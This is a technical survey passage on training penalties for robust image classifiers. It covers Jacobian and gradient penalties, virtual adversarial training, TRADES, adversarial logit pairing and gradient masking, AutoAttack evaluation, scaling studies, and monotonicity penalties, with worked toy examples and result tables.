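A network can thus lower a loss-gradient penalty by inflating its logits. This also hampers attacks that follow the loss gradient, because it leaves the gradient close to zero. Measurements by Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, fit this account. On an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, a common image network, a ten-step gradient attack failed on only 0.25% of images. The absolute entries of the loss gradient summed to 0.030 on average for those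 images and to 3,021 for the rest. The weaker attack probably missed those images because the network's confidence was saturated. They were still vulnerable, since AutoAttack, a set of stronger attacks that includes one without gradients, reduced accuracy to zero. This is gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because gradient-based attacks fail.

The Jacobian does not shrink as confidence grows, but its size alone does not determine how large a perturbation a prediction can withstand. In the toy model, the distance from (1, 1) to the decision boundary is the logit divided by the length of its gradient, $3/\sqrt{5} = 1.34$, for both sets of weights. Halving the weights would cut the Jacobian penalty by three quarters without moving the boundary. However, the smaller logits would increase the classification loss, and only the two terms together push the boundary away from the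 training examples.

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* that a loss-gradient penalty discourages reliance on fragile features of the labelled class but overlooks those of other classes. They instead penalise the gradient of $\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$, which equals $\sum_c p_c \nabla_x z_c$ and does not vanish when the network is confident. In principle, a network could still make this gradient zero everywhere, without changing any probability, by subtracting $\log\sum_c e^{z_c}$ from every logit.

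### Estimating the Jacobian norm

Computing $\|J\|_F^2$ exactly takes one backward pass per class, or 1,000 passes for ImageNet. Hoffman and colleagues replace them with a single random projection:

1. For each training input, draw $C$ independent standard Gaussian numbers and divide the list by its length, which gives a random unit vector $v$.
2. Multiply each logit by the matching entry of $v$ and add up the results, so that the $C$ logits become one number, $v\cdot z$.
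3. Run one backward pass to get the derivative of this number with respect to the input, which is $vJ$.
4. Square its length, multiply by $C$ and average over the batch.
5. Multiply by half the penalty weight, add the result to the classification loss and run a further backward pass to update the parameters.

The estimate includes the factor $C$ because each squared entry of a random unit vector averages $1/C$. In the toy model, with $v = (\cos\phi, \sin\phi)$, the estimate is $10\cos^2\phi$, which ranges from 0 to 10 and averages 5, the correct value. Hoffman and colleagues prove that the variance of one estimate, divided by the square of its mean, is at most $2(C-1)/(C+2)$. The toy model has $C = 2$ and meets this bound exactly, at 0.5. The bound is below 2 for any number of classes, so with 100 inputs of similar sensitivity in a batch, the standard error of the average is at most about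 14% of its mean.

Training took about 1.3 times as long as usual for a small network on MNIST and about twice as long for a larger one on CIFAR-10. Another way to save time is to estimate the size of the loss gradient from finite differences, which avoids double backpropagation. Finlay (2019) did this in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* and trained ImageNet networks in 33 hours on four consumer-grade graphics processors.

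On MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues' penalty cut the Jacobian norm from 32.9 to 1.1 and left clean accuracy at about 99%. On CIFAR-10, it cut a small network's Jacobian norm from 115.1 to 4.0, and clean accuracy fell from 76.8% to 75.4%. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, raised clean accuracy to 80.7% but also increased the norm to 184.2, so good clean accuracy does not require a small Jacobian.

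The same penalty made the MNIST network more resistant to Gaussian noise than weight decay or dropout did. It also beat adversarial training under two iterative attacks, but the adversarial training was weak. Its perturbations came from a single gradient step of at most 0.01 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, whereas one of the test attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.125. In single runs on ImageNet, the penalty helped against attacks but made no visible difference under Gaussian noise, even though its formula is derived from that kind of noise. Hoffman and colleagues suspect that the network was already robust to noise.

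The MNIST networks classified digits from USPS, a separate collection, with 80.4% accuracy when trained without a penalty, 81.3% with the Jacobian penalty and 83.3% with weight decay. The first two figures have overlapping confidence intervals, so the result is little evidence that the benefit of a smaller Jacobian carries over to new data.

### Slopes and finite perturbations

A derivative describes the effect of infinitesimal perturbations, but real perturbations are finite. If an attacker can change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$, then to first order the loss can rise by at most $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L_0\|_1$, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. At (1, 1) in the toy model, with a positive label and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this estimate is 0.014 and the true rise is 0.016. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the estimate is 0.14 and the true rise is 0.64.

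A nonlinear model's prediction can be unstable even where its derivatives are zero. For example, a score might stay at 3 while $x_2$ is above 0.9, then drop linearly to −3 as $x_2$ falls to 0.8. At $x_2 = 1$ its first and second derivatives are both zero, yet lowering $x_2$ by 0.2 reverses the prediction.

Curvature penalties are the main response to this problem, and the example shows why they have to use more than one point. *Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa* (Moosavi-Dezfooli et al., 2018) introduced CURE, which penalises the squared difference between the loss gradient at the anchor and the gradient a short step away. If the slope is small at the anchor and changes little over the step, the loss cannot rise much along it. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin et al., 2019) penalises the largest gap between the loss and its first-order approximation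 anywhere in the neighbourhood. Finding that gap takes a search, which makes the method partly a worst-case penalty. The method also needs a separate term for the slope, because a steep but linear loss has no gap.

### Natural gradients against adversarial training

Researchers had long regarded loss-gradient penalties as much weaker than adversarial training on large datasets, although Finlay claimed they were competitive. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested this again on ImageNet with a Swin Transformer, a modern image network. They penalised $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x L_0\|_1$ at $\varepsilon = 4/255$, after adjusting for pixel scaling, and computed the penalty only on natural images. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the attack columns show accuracy under AutoAttack.

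| Training | Clean | Attack of 1/255 | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

The penalised network was 4.5 points less accurate than the adversarially trained network under the strongest attack, but used 63% as much computing time. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the penalty's success, because AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, and adversarial images made for the adversarially trained network were less effective against the penalised network than those made for the penalised network. Both methods lowered clean accuracy by more than 6 points.

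Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier attempts to the activation function, the simple nonlinear operation that each unit applies. The common choice, ReLU, outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. A ReLU network is therefore made of linear pieces, and its slope jumps where they meet, which makes a penalty on slopes hard to minimise by gradient descent. They trained versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in this operation. With ReLU, the penalised network reached 16.9% clean accuracy and 6.8% under attack. With GeLU, a smooth alternative, it reached 60.3% and 30.0%. The same change improved the accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack by only about 1 point. Hoffman and colleagues had used ReLU on CIFAR-10 without such a collapse, perhaps because they needed much less regularisation.

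The remaining gap to adversarial training supports the concern about finite perturbations. At the natural images, the Swin networks from the two methods were nearly identical in slope and curvature. The average length of the loss gradient was 0.31 for both, and the curvature relative to the slope was 2.15 with the penalty and 2.17 with adversarial training, so even second derivatives at those images would not have distinguished the networks. Slope and curvature grew faster in the penalised network, however, on the way from a natural image to an attacked copy. Its loss was also further from a straight line within the neighbourhood, with an average squared error more than twice as large.

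The direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. In another experiment, the same researchers did not limit gradient size and only rewarded the network when the gradient of a likely class's logit lined up with the edges in the image. That network scored 35.0% under the 4/255 attack, with 76.8% clean accuracy. *Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias* claims that a related penalty, on the fine-grained components of the input gradient, more than doubles accuracy under a gradient attack on CIFAR-10. That can still be a small gain when the accuracy of ordinary networks under attack is close to zero.

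### Letting the data choose the directions

Tangent propagation needs a designer who knows which directions are harmless. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, try to learn them from the training inputs. They first estimate the density $p$ of those inputs, or rather the gradient of its logarithm, which points to where inputs become more common. For a single output $f$, such as the probability of the predicted class, the penalty is the average of

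$$\big(\Delta f + \nabla\log p\cdot\nabla f\big)^2$$

over the training inputs. Under smoothness conditions, this average equals

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla^2 f\|_F^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\big[\nabla f^\top H\,\nabla f\big], \qquad H = -\nabla^2\log p,$$

which is a curvature penalty plus a slope penalty whose strength depends on direction.

If $f$ is the toy logit and the features are independent Gaussians with standard deviations $a_1$ and $a_2$, the curvature term is zero and the penalty is $w_1^2/a_1^2 + w_2^2/a_2^2$. When both standard deviations are 1, this equals 5, the plain Jacobian penalty. When $a_2$ is 0.5, it rises to 17, of which 16 comes from $w_2$. The penalty is thus heaviest in directions where the training data barely vary. The rationale is that moving in those directions leads away from realistic inputs. This helps against noise but doesn't protect against a spurious feature that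 varies as widely in the training data as the durable one, as colour did in the coloured-shapes example.

Kozyra and Reinert compared penalties on several small tasks, including heartbeat classification from electrocardiograms with recorded noise mixed in. They chose the penalty strengths using clean data only. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over three training runs. For heartbeats, accuracy is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes.

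| Test data | No penalty | Jacobian penalty | TASER | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 89.30 | 92.03 | 92.21 | 91.68 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 73.36 | 81.39 | 81.78 | 82.87 |
| MNIST, corrupted | 78.84 | 84.05 | 86.45 | 84.46 |
| Heartbeats, corrupted | 71.13 | 76.75 | 79.90 | 79.46 |

On CIFAR-10, the plain Jacobian penalty accounts for most of the gain. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 points. Part of this reflects a better classifier overall, since clean accuracy rose by 2.7 points, but the gap between clean and corrupted accuracy also narrowed from 15.9 points to 10.6. The penalty uses no perturbed copies, so exposure to noise during training cannot explain this result, although it could explain the gain from stability training. However, the comparison does not include a network trained on labelled noisy copies, a simpler method that might work as well.

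When models were trained to predict the drug content of tablets from their spectra, the plain Jacobian penalty lowered the mean squared error from 0.056 to 0.048 on the instrument that supplied the training data, but on a second instrument the error rose from 0.072 to 0.076. TASER lowered both errors, to 0.045 and 0.062. Kozyra and Reinert also prove that, under further conditions on the density, a small penalty limits how far the average of $f$ can move when the input distribution shifts, although this does not limit the number of errors.

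TASER's effect depends heavily on the rest of the training procedure. It raised accuracy under attack by an average of 6.3 points when added to several kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation. When Kozyra and Reinert repeated one of these experiments with the usual random crops and flips, TASER lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 12.2. They suspect that their density model did not match the cropped and flipped images on which they computed the penalty. In the corruption experiments, they had computed it on the unaltered images.

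## Penalising the worst perturbation

A derivative penalty measures the slope at one point, and an output-difference penalty measures the change at whichever copies training happens to draw. A worst-case penalty uses the perturbation, within some permitted size $\varepsilon$, that changes the output most:

$$R(x;\theta) = \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big).$$

Here $D$ is a distance between outputs, such as the KL divergence, and $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the perturbation, usually its length or the largest change to any single feature.

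Finding this maximum exactly is impractical for a large network, so training approximates it with a search, usually projected gradient descent (PGD). The search starts from the anchor plus a small random displacement, because $D$ is at its minimum at the anchor and has no slope there. Each step computes how $D$ changes with each input value and moves every value a fixed amount in the direction that increases $D$. If a step leaves the permitted region, the search moves the copy back to the nearest permitted point. After a set number of steps, often ten, training holds the copy fixed and updates the weights to lower the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times $D$. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, say that training with such a search typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

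In the toy model at (1, 1), if each feature can move by up to 0.5, the worst copy is (0.5, 0.5), where the logit is 1.5 and the KL divergence from the anchor is 0.082. The divergence rises in both directions from the anchor, so half of all random starts lead the search to the opposite corner, (1.5, 1.5), where the divergence is only 0.034. The search therefore gives only a lower bound on the true maximum, and it can be far below that maximum.

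### Average and worst case

For a linear score $s = w\cdot x$ with $d$ features, a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w\cdot\delta$. Among perturbations of length $\varepsilon$, the largest squared change is $\varepsilon^2\|w\|^2$, which occurs when $\delta$ points along $w$. If the direction is random, all directions are equally likely, so $\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top] = (\varepsilon^2/d)\,I$ and

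$$\mathbb{E}\,(w\cdot\delta)^2 = w^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]\,w = \frac{\varepsilon^2\|w\|^2}{d}.$$

The average squared change is thus the worst-case squared change divided by $d$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a typical random perturbation changes a linear score about 55 times less than the worst perturbation of the same length. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends this relation to nonlinear classifiers.

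The gap is just as visible in trained networks. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using Zheng and colleagues' stability training, which adds random Gaussian noise. The network classified 94.64% of clean images correctly, but only 0.15% under a 20-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For a single linear score, the two penalties differ only by a factor of $d$, which can be absorbed into $\lambda$, but this is not true of a network with several outputs. For small perturbations, the KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, where $H = J^\top F J$ combines the Jacobian with the Fisher matrix. If $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$ are the eigenvalues of $H$, the worst case is $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\mu_1$ and the random average is $\tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2(\mu_1 + \dots + \mu_d)/d$. As Miyato, Maeda and colleagues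 (2017) explain in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, a random penalty therefore acts on the sum of the eigenvalues, while a worst-case penalty acts only on the largest. With $C$ classes, at most $C-1$ eigenvalues are non-zero, because $F$ ignores equal changes to all logits, so for a CIFAR-10 image the average is at most 9/3,072 of the worst case, or about 0.3%.

### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato and colleagues introduced the method they built on this analysis in an earlier paper, *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015). The penalty is the KL divergence from the anchor's output to the output at the worst perturbation, with a stop-gradient on the anchor. The method is called "virtual" because the search for this perturbation uses the network's own output in place of a label.

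Under the approximation above, the worst small perturbation points along the eigenvector of $H$ that belongs to $\mu_1$. Power iteration approximates this direction by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by $H$ and rescaling it. This does not require building $H$, because the gradient of the KL divergence at a tiny displacement $\xi v$ is approximately $\xi Hv$, so one backward pass gives the product. In the toy model, one iteration gives exactly the direction (1, 2), up to sign, from almost any starting vector. One iteration was also enough on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, where the error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. With one iteration, training takes at most three times as much computation as it does without the penalty.

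Miyato and colleagues compared this penalty with the same penalty applied in a random direction. The table gives the percentage error on ordinary test images. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers. The last three rows use the remaining training images without labels.

| Task | No penalty | Random direction | Worst direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all labels | 1.11 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
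| CIFAR-10, all labels | 6.67 | 6.30 | 5.81 |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels | – | 8.41 | 6.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | – | 18.56 | 14.87 |
| MNIST, 100 labels | – | 6.81 | 1.36 |

Penalising the worst direction worked better than penalising random ones every time, and the margin was largest where labels were scarce. Part of the reason could be that random directions make the training gradient noisier. On MNIST, the noise relative to the gradient's size was up to three times higher. To test this, the team averaged nine random perturbations per update, which removed the difference in noise early in training, and gave the random penalty the weight that worked best for it, 7. It still did worse than the worst-case penalty with a weight of 1, so the direction itself matters. These gains are all in clean accuracy, on models from 2017 or earlier.

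### Splitting robust error in two

Zhang and colleagues reached a similar penalty from a different goal, robustness to attack. Their method, TRADES, rests on a decomposition of error. With two classes, let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and let the sign of a score $f(x)$ be the prediction. The robust error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}$ is the share of inputs for which the prediction is wrong somewhere within distance $\varepsilon$. Each such input falls into exactly one of two groups. If the prediction is wrong at the anchor, the input counts towards the natural error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$. If it is right at the anchor but wrong at some nearby point, the decision boundary must pass within $\varepsilon$ of the anchor, and the input counts towards the boundary error $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$. Hence

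$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

Both terms count mistakes, so they have no useful gradient, and training needs smooth substitutes. Cross-entropy replaces the natural error. For the boundary error, note that the prediction changes between $x$ and $x'$ only if $f(x)f(x') \le 0$, a condition that does not involve the label. Take any non-negative function $\phi$ that is at least 1 whenever its argument is zero or negative, such as $\log_2(1+e^{-u})$. Then, for any positive constant $c$,

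$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} \le \mathbb{E}\,\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \phi\!\left(\frac{f(x)\,f(x')}{c}\right).$$

For more than two classes, TRADES minimises

$$-\log p_y(x) + \lambda \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big).$$

(Zhang and colleagues write the weight as $1/\lambda$.) They describe the extension to several classes as a heuristic, and the KL term is not an upper bound on the boundary error. If a perturbation moves the probability of the positive class from 0.51 to 0.49, the label changes but the KL divergence is only 0.0008, whereas $\phi$ is at least 1. The KL term penalises changes in the output wherever they happen, and the classification loss has to keep the anchors away from the boundary. *THAT* (2021) describes a further weakness in problems with many classes, where classes of near-zero probability account for most of the TRADES objective.

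Natural error and robust error can conflict, for example when the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into strips of width $\varepsilon$ whose true labels alternate. The perfect classifier has a natural error of 0 but a robust error of 100%, because every point lies within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary. Both errors are 50% for a constant classifier. As the penalty weight grows, the best solution changes from the perfect classifier to the constant one.

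### The label at the perturbed point

Standard adversarial training, which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) formulates as an inner maximisation and an outer minimisation, has no separate penalty. It simply minimises the classification loss on the worst copy, using the true label. The identity that relates the loss on a labelled copy to the KL divergence makes the comparison exact. In the toy model with a positive label, the worst copy is (0.5, 0.5), and its loss is

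$$0.201 = 0.049 + 0.082 + 0.071,$$

which is the anchor's loss plus the KL divergence plus a term that depends on the label. At the same perturbed copy, TRADES with $\lambda = 1$ has the first two terms and lacks the third.

The missing term matters most where the network is wrong. If the true class at (1, 1) is negative, adversarial training picks the copy (1.5, 1.5), where the loss is 4.511 = 3.049 + 0.034 + 1.429, and lowers the score there. The TRADES search still picks (0.5, 0.5), where the output is closer to the truth than at the anchor, and penalises the difference between the two outputs. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) describes this as a known problem with TRADES, which pulls the two outputs together whether or not the anchor's prediction is right. A follow-up method, MART, treats misclassified inputs separately.

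Despite this flaw, TRADES did better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The clean and attacked accuracies that Zhang and colleagues report give each part of the decomposition by subtraction, as a percentage of test images.

| Training | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 12.70 | 40.26 | 52.96 |
| TRADES, λ = 1 | 11.36 | 39.50 | 50.86 |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 15.08 | 28.31 | 43.39 |

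With a weight of 1, TRADES is close to adversarial training, as expected from the identity. Most of the improvement appears at a weight of 6, which lowers boundary error by 12 points and raises natural error by 2.4 points compared with adversarial training. Increasing the attack from 20 steps to 1,000 lowered accuracy by only another 0.18 points at the higher weight, so the result did not depend on stopping the search early. On MNIST the two methods were level, at 96.07% and 96.01% under attack. TRADES also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers saw only the predicted labels.

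### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) added a penalty on the distance between the logits of a clean image and those of its attacked copy. The attack aimed to fool the classifier rather than to maximise this distance, and on ImageNet it steered each copy towards a chosen wrong class. The main version applied the classification loss equally to clean and attacked images.

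On ImageNet, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel value, reported accuracy under attack rose from 3.9% with adversarial training alone to 27.9% with pairing. The gains were more modest on two smaller datasets, MNIST (from 93.2% to 96.4%) and SVHN (from 44.4% to 46.9%). The ImageNet attacks used at most ten steps.

Kannan and colleagues also tried two penalties that took less compute and used no attack in training. Clean logit pairing penalised the distance between the logits of two randomly chosen images, usually of different classes, and logit squeezing penalised the size of the logits. To their surprise, these also seemed to give high robustness on MNIST. In hindsight this was a warning sign, because there is no obvious reason why making the outputs for a 3 and a 7 more alike would help the classifier withstand an attack on either image.

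Within months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested the ImageNet model that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of attack steps from the released code's default of 20 to 100 reduced accuracy considerably. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the model assigned 98.6% of images to the wrong class chosen by the attacker. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. The re-evaluation therefore shows that the released model was not robust, but it does not strictly refute the 27.9% figure.

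In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested more versions of logit pairing on more datasets. On MNIST, a model with logit squeezing scored 70.6% under the usual 40-step attack. It scored 39.0% when the attack took 200 larger steps, and 5.0% when the attack could also restart from 10,000 random points. Clean logit pairing fell from 62.4% to 4.1%. They also tested a second released model, for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent under a weak attack (10 steps, one start) and a strong attack (400 steps, 100 starts).

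| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released pairing model | 72.0 | 31.8 | 3.6 |
| Half of the images attacked | 46.3 | 25.1 | 9.4 |
| Half attacked, with pairing | 45.2 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| All images attacked | 41.2 | 25.5 | 16.3 |
| All attacked, with pairing | 37.0 | 25.4 | 16.5 |

The released model was the best of the five under the weak attack and the worst under the strong one. Pairing added 4.1 points when half the training images were attacked. When all of them were, it added only 0.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.2 points. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, pairing helped in some combinations and slightly hurt in others. Mosbach and colleagues were unsure whether even the remaining gains reflected real robustness.

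### Why a pairing penalty can mask gradients

The loss depends only on the perturbed copy that the search returns. Training can therefore lower the penalty by making the output steady throughout the neighbourhood, or by reshaping the output so that the search stops at a harmless point, which is called gradient masking. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that logit pairing sometimes produced a bumpier surface with a dip close to the image. Gradient attacks needed more steps on such surfaces.

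In the earlier example of a score that is flat around the anchor but drops steeply nearby, a search from $x_2 = 1$ finds no slope and does not move, so the measured penalty is zero. If the search starts at a random point between 0.8 and 1.2, it has a 25% chance of landing on the slope, between 0.8 and 0.9, and from there it finds the failure. With ten such starts, the chance that at least one finds it is 94%. In an image with thousands of values, useful starting points can be far rarer, which is why thousands of restarts made such a difference on MNIST.

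Adversarial training also relies on a search and can fail in a similar way, particularly with one-step attacks. But its loss compares the perturbed output with the true label, whereas a pairing penalty compares two outputs that both depend on the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) argue that comparing two such outputs makes it easier for the network to overfit to the search. They also found that TRADES itself sometimes masks gradients.

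They trained networks on CIFAR-100 that differed only in their random seeds. One network had 24.4% accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack and 20.3% under AutoAttack. Another had 28.7% under the gradient attack but only 10.4% under AutoAttack. An attack that uses no gradients lowered the second network's accuracy to 12.2%, compared with 24.3% for the first, which is strong evidence of gradient masking in the second. With a batch size of 256, masking occurred in all 10 runs at a penalty weight of 1, in 7 of 10 at a weight of 3, and in none at a weight of 6.

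In one such run, the gradient of the KL term spiked when the masking began, while the gradient of the classification loss stayed steady. This fits the explanation, but it comes from a single run. Some networks later recovered without intervention. Selecting the final network by its accuracy under the ten-step attack would have favoured the masked one, so the choice of attack matters during training as well as in the final test.

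### Stronger tests

Other defences had similar problems to logit pairing. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. A failed attack does not prove that a network is robust, so Mosbach and colleagues recommended that researchers try many step sizes and step counts, with many random restarts.

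*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) turned this kind of advice into a fixed procedure, AutoAttack. It combines two improved versions of PGD that maximise different losses, a third attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the network still classifies it correctly under all four attacks. The settings are the same for every model, so nobody can make a defence look good by tuning the attack badly. AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still describes it as a widely accepted protocol.

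Researchers also look for symptoms of masking, such as a gradient-free attack succeeding where a gradient-based one fails. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a network may mask its gradients without showing any of the five symptoms usually checked.

### Penalties, data and computing power

The TRADES penalty has remained in use as data and computing power have grown. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) used it with a weight of 5, along with 300 million synthetic training images, to train a CIFAR-10 network. The network reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack with changes of up to 8/255, about 3 points above the previous record. In 2019, TRADES had reached 57% under a weaker attack. The penalty is nearly the same in both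 cases, so most of the 17-point rise must have come from the data, the size of the network, the computing power and other refinements of training.

It is harder to say how much the penalty still contributes, because Bartoldson and colleagues did not train a comparable network without it. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) describes the same problem across RobustBench, whose entries differ so much in architecture, training budget and synthetic data that the effect of the training method is difficult to isolate. It adds that massive synthetic datasets may make networks look more robust than they are.

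Outside adversarial training, model size seems to matter more than the amount of data. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 vision models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Ten times as much data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, and a model ten times as large reduced it by 13.4%. Some models trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more images.

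Theory gives a reason to expect model size to matter. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions on noisy data, a classifier needs on the order of $nd$ parameters to fit $n$ training examples of dimension $d$ closely while keeping its decision boundary far from typical inputs. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, that is about 150 million parameters. This is only a rough guide, since the theorem leaves out constant factors and the images may vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

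Increasing scale also has limits. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to networks of 6 to 316 million parameters and predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%. They estimated that matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over $10^{21}$ for their best network. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer looked like their original class. On such images, a worst-case penalty discourages the network from changing its output even though the right answer has changed.

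## Penalising violations of monotonicity

A stability penalty discourages every change in the output, including changes that reflect a real change in the evidence. A monotonicity penalty is suitable when designers know the direction of a legitimate change but not its size. A lender, for example, may not know how much a higher income should raise an applicant's score but be certain that it should never lower the score.

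### The hinge penalty

Let $M$ be the set of features the rule covers. A function $h$ is partially monotone in $M$ if raising any feature in $M$, with all other features fixed, never lowers $h$. For a differentiable function, this means $\partial h/\partial x_i \ge 0$ for every feature $i$ in $M$ at every input. If the output must never rise instead, the inequality is reversed.

The usual penalty squares the slopes that break the rule and ignores the rest:

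$$\Omega(h) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\sum_{i\in M}\max\Big(0,\,-\frac{\partial h(x)}{\partial x_i}\Big)^2\Big].$$

The function $\max(0,\cdot)$ is called a hinge because it is flat on one side of zero and rises on the other. $D$ is the distribution of inputs at which training computes the slopes. Monteiro, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Monotonicity Regularization*, found that the choice of $D$ largely determines where the trained model satisfies the monotonicity constraint.

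If the toy model's score must never fall as $x_2$ rises, the penalty is $\max(0,-w_2)^2$, which is zero at the current weight of 2. If $w_2$ were −0.5, the penalty would be 0.25 and its derivative −1, so gradient descent would raise $w_2$. The derivative shrinks in magnitude as $w_2$ approaches zero from below and is zero for positive values. Tangent propagation uses the penalty $w_2^2$, which pushes the weight towards zero whether it is positive or negative.

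Most stability penalties are zero for a constant classifier. The monotonicity penalty is too, but it is also zero for every other function that obeys the rule. If the rule is true of the task, the ideal classifier has a penalty of zero, so even a very large penalty weight need not reduce accuracy. Monteiro and colleagues used a weight of 10,000 in their main experiments. However, the penalty cannot correct a model that relies too heavily on a feature in the permitted direction, as the toy model does with $x_2$.

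With more than two classes, it matters which output the penalty uses. The slope of a class's log-probability is

$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i} - \sum_{c'} p_{c'}\frac{\partial z_{c'}}{\partial x_i},$$

so a class can lose probability while its own logit rises. If three equally likely classes have logit slopes of 1, 4 and 1, the log-probability of the first class falls at a rate of 1. A penalty on that class's logit would miss the violation, but a penalty on its log-probability would catch it. Penalising the probability itself would also catch it, but the slopes of probabilities shrink towards zero where the model is confident, and the penalty shrinks with them.

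### Construction, proof and search

Unlike a penalty, several other methods give a guarantee, at the price of restricting the network or adding computation.

The oldest method forbids negative weights. If every weight is zero or positive and no unit's output falls when its input rises, the network's output never falls when one of its inputs rises. Monteiro and colleagues note that this restriction makes predictions less accurate. One reason is that ReLU, a common activation function, is convex, so its slope never decreases. Adding and composing ReLUs with non-negative weights gives another convex function. A ReLU network of this kind therefore cannot represent an effect that levels off, as when the tenth year of a job applicant's experience matters less than the first.

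Lattice models store a value at each corner of a grid and interpolate between them. The model is monotone in a feature if the stored values never decrease along that feature's axis. The simplest grid has two positions per feature, so it has $2^d$ corners for $d$ features, or 8,192 for 13 features and 8.6 billion for 33. Later variants scale better. Another design outputs the integral of a network whose values are always positive, so the slope is positive everywhere. However, training requires differentiating through the integral.

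*Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021) describes a method that controls both stability and monotonicity. The method rescales the weights during training so that the output of a network $g$ cannot change faster than a chosen rate $L$. The slope of $g$ in any feature $x_i$ is then at least $-L$, so adding $L\,x_i$ to the output makes the slope in that feature at least zero. The new slope is also at most $2L$, which limits the model's sensitivity to the feature. Physicists have used a classifier of this kind to select particle decays in real time at the Large Hadron Collider.

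Certification leaves the network unrestricted and checks it after training. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes training with the hinge penalty and then trying to prove that the trained network is monotone. A ReLU network consists of linear pieces, so the proof has to show that no piece has a forbidden slope. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so the proof takes a lot of computation. If the proof fails, the designer has to train again, perhaps several times.

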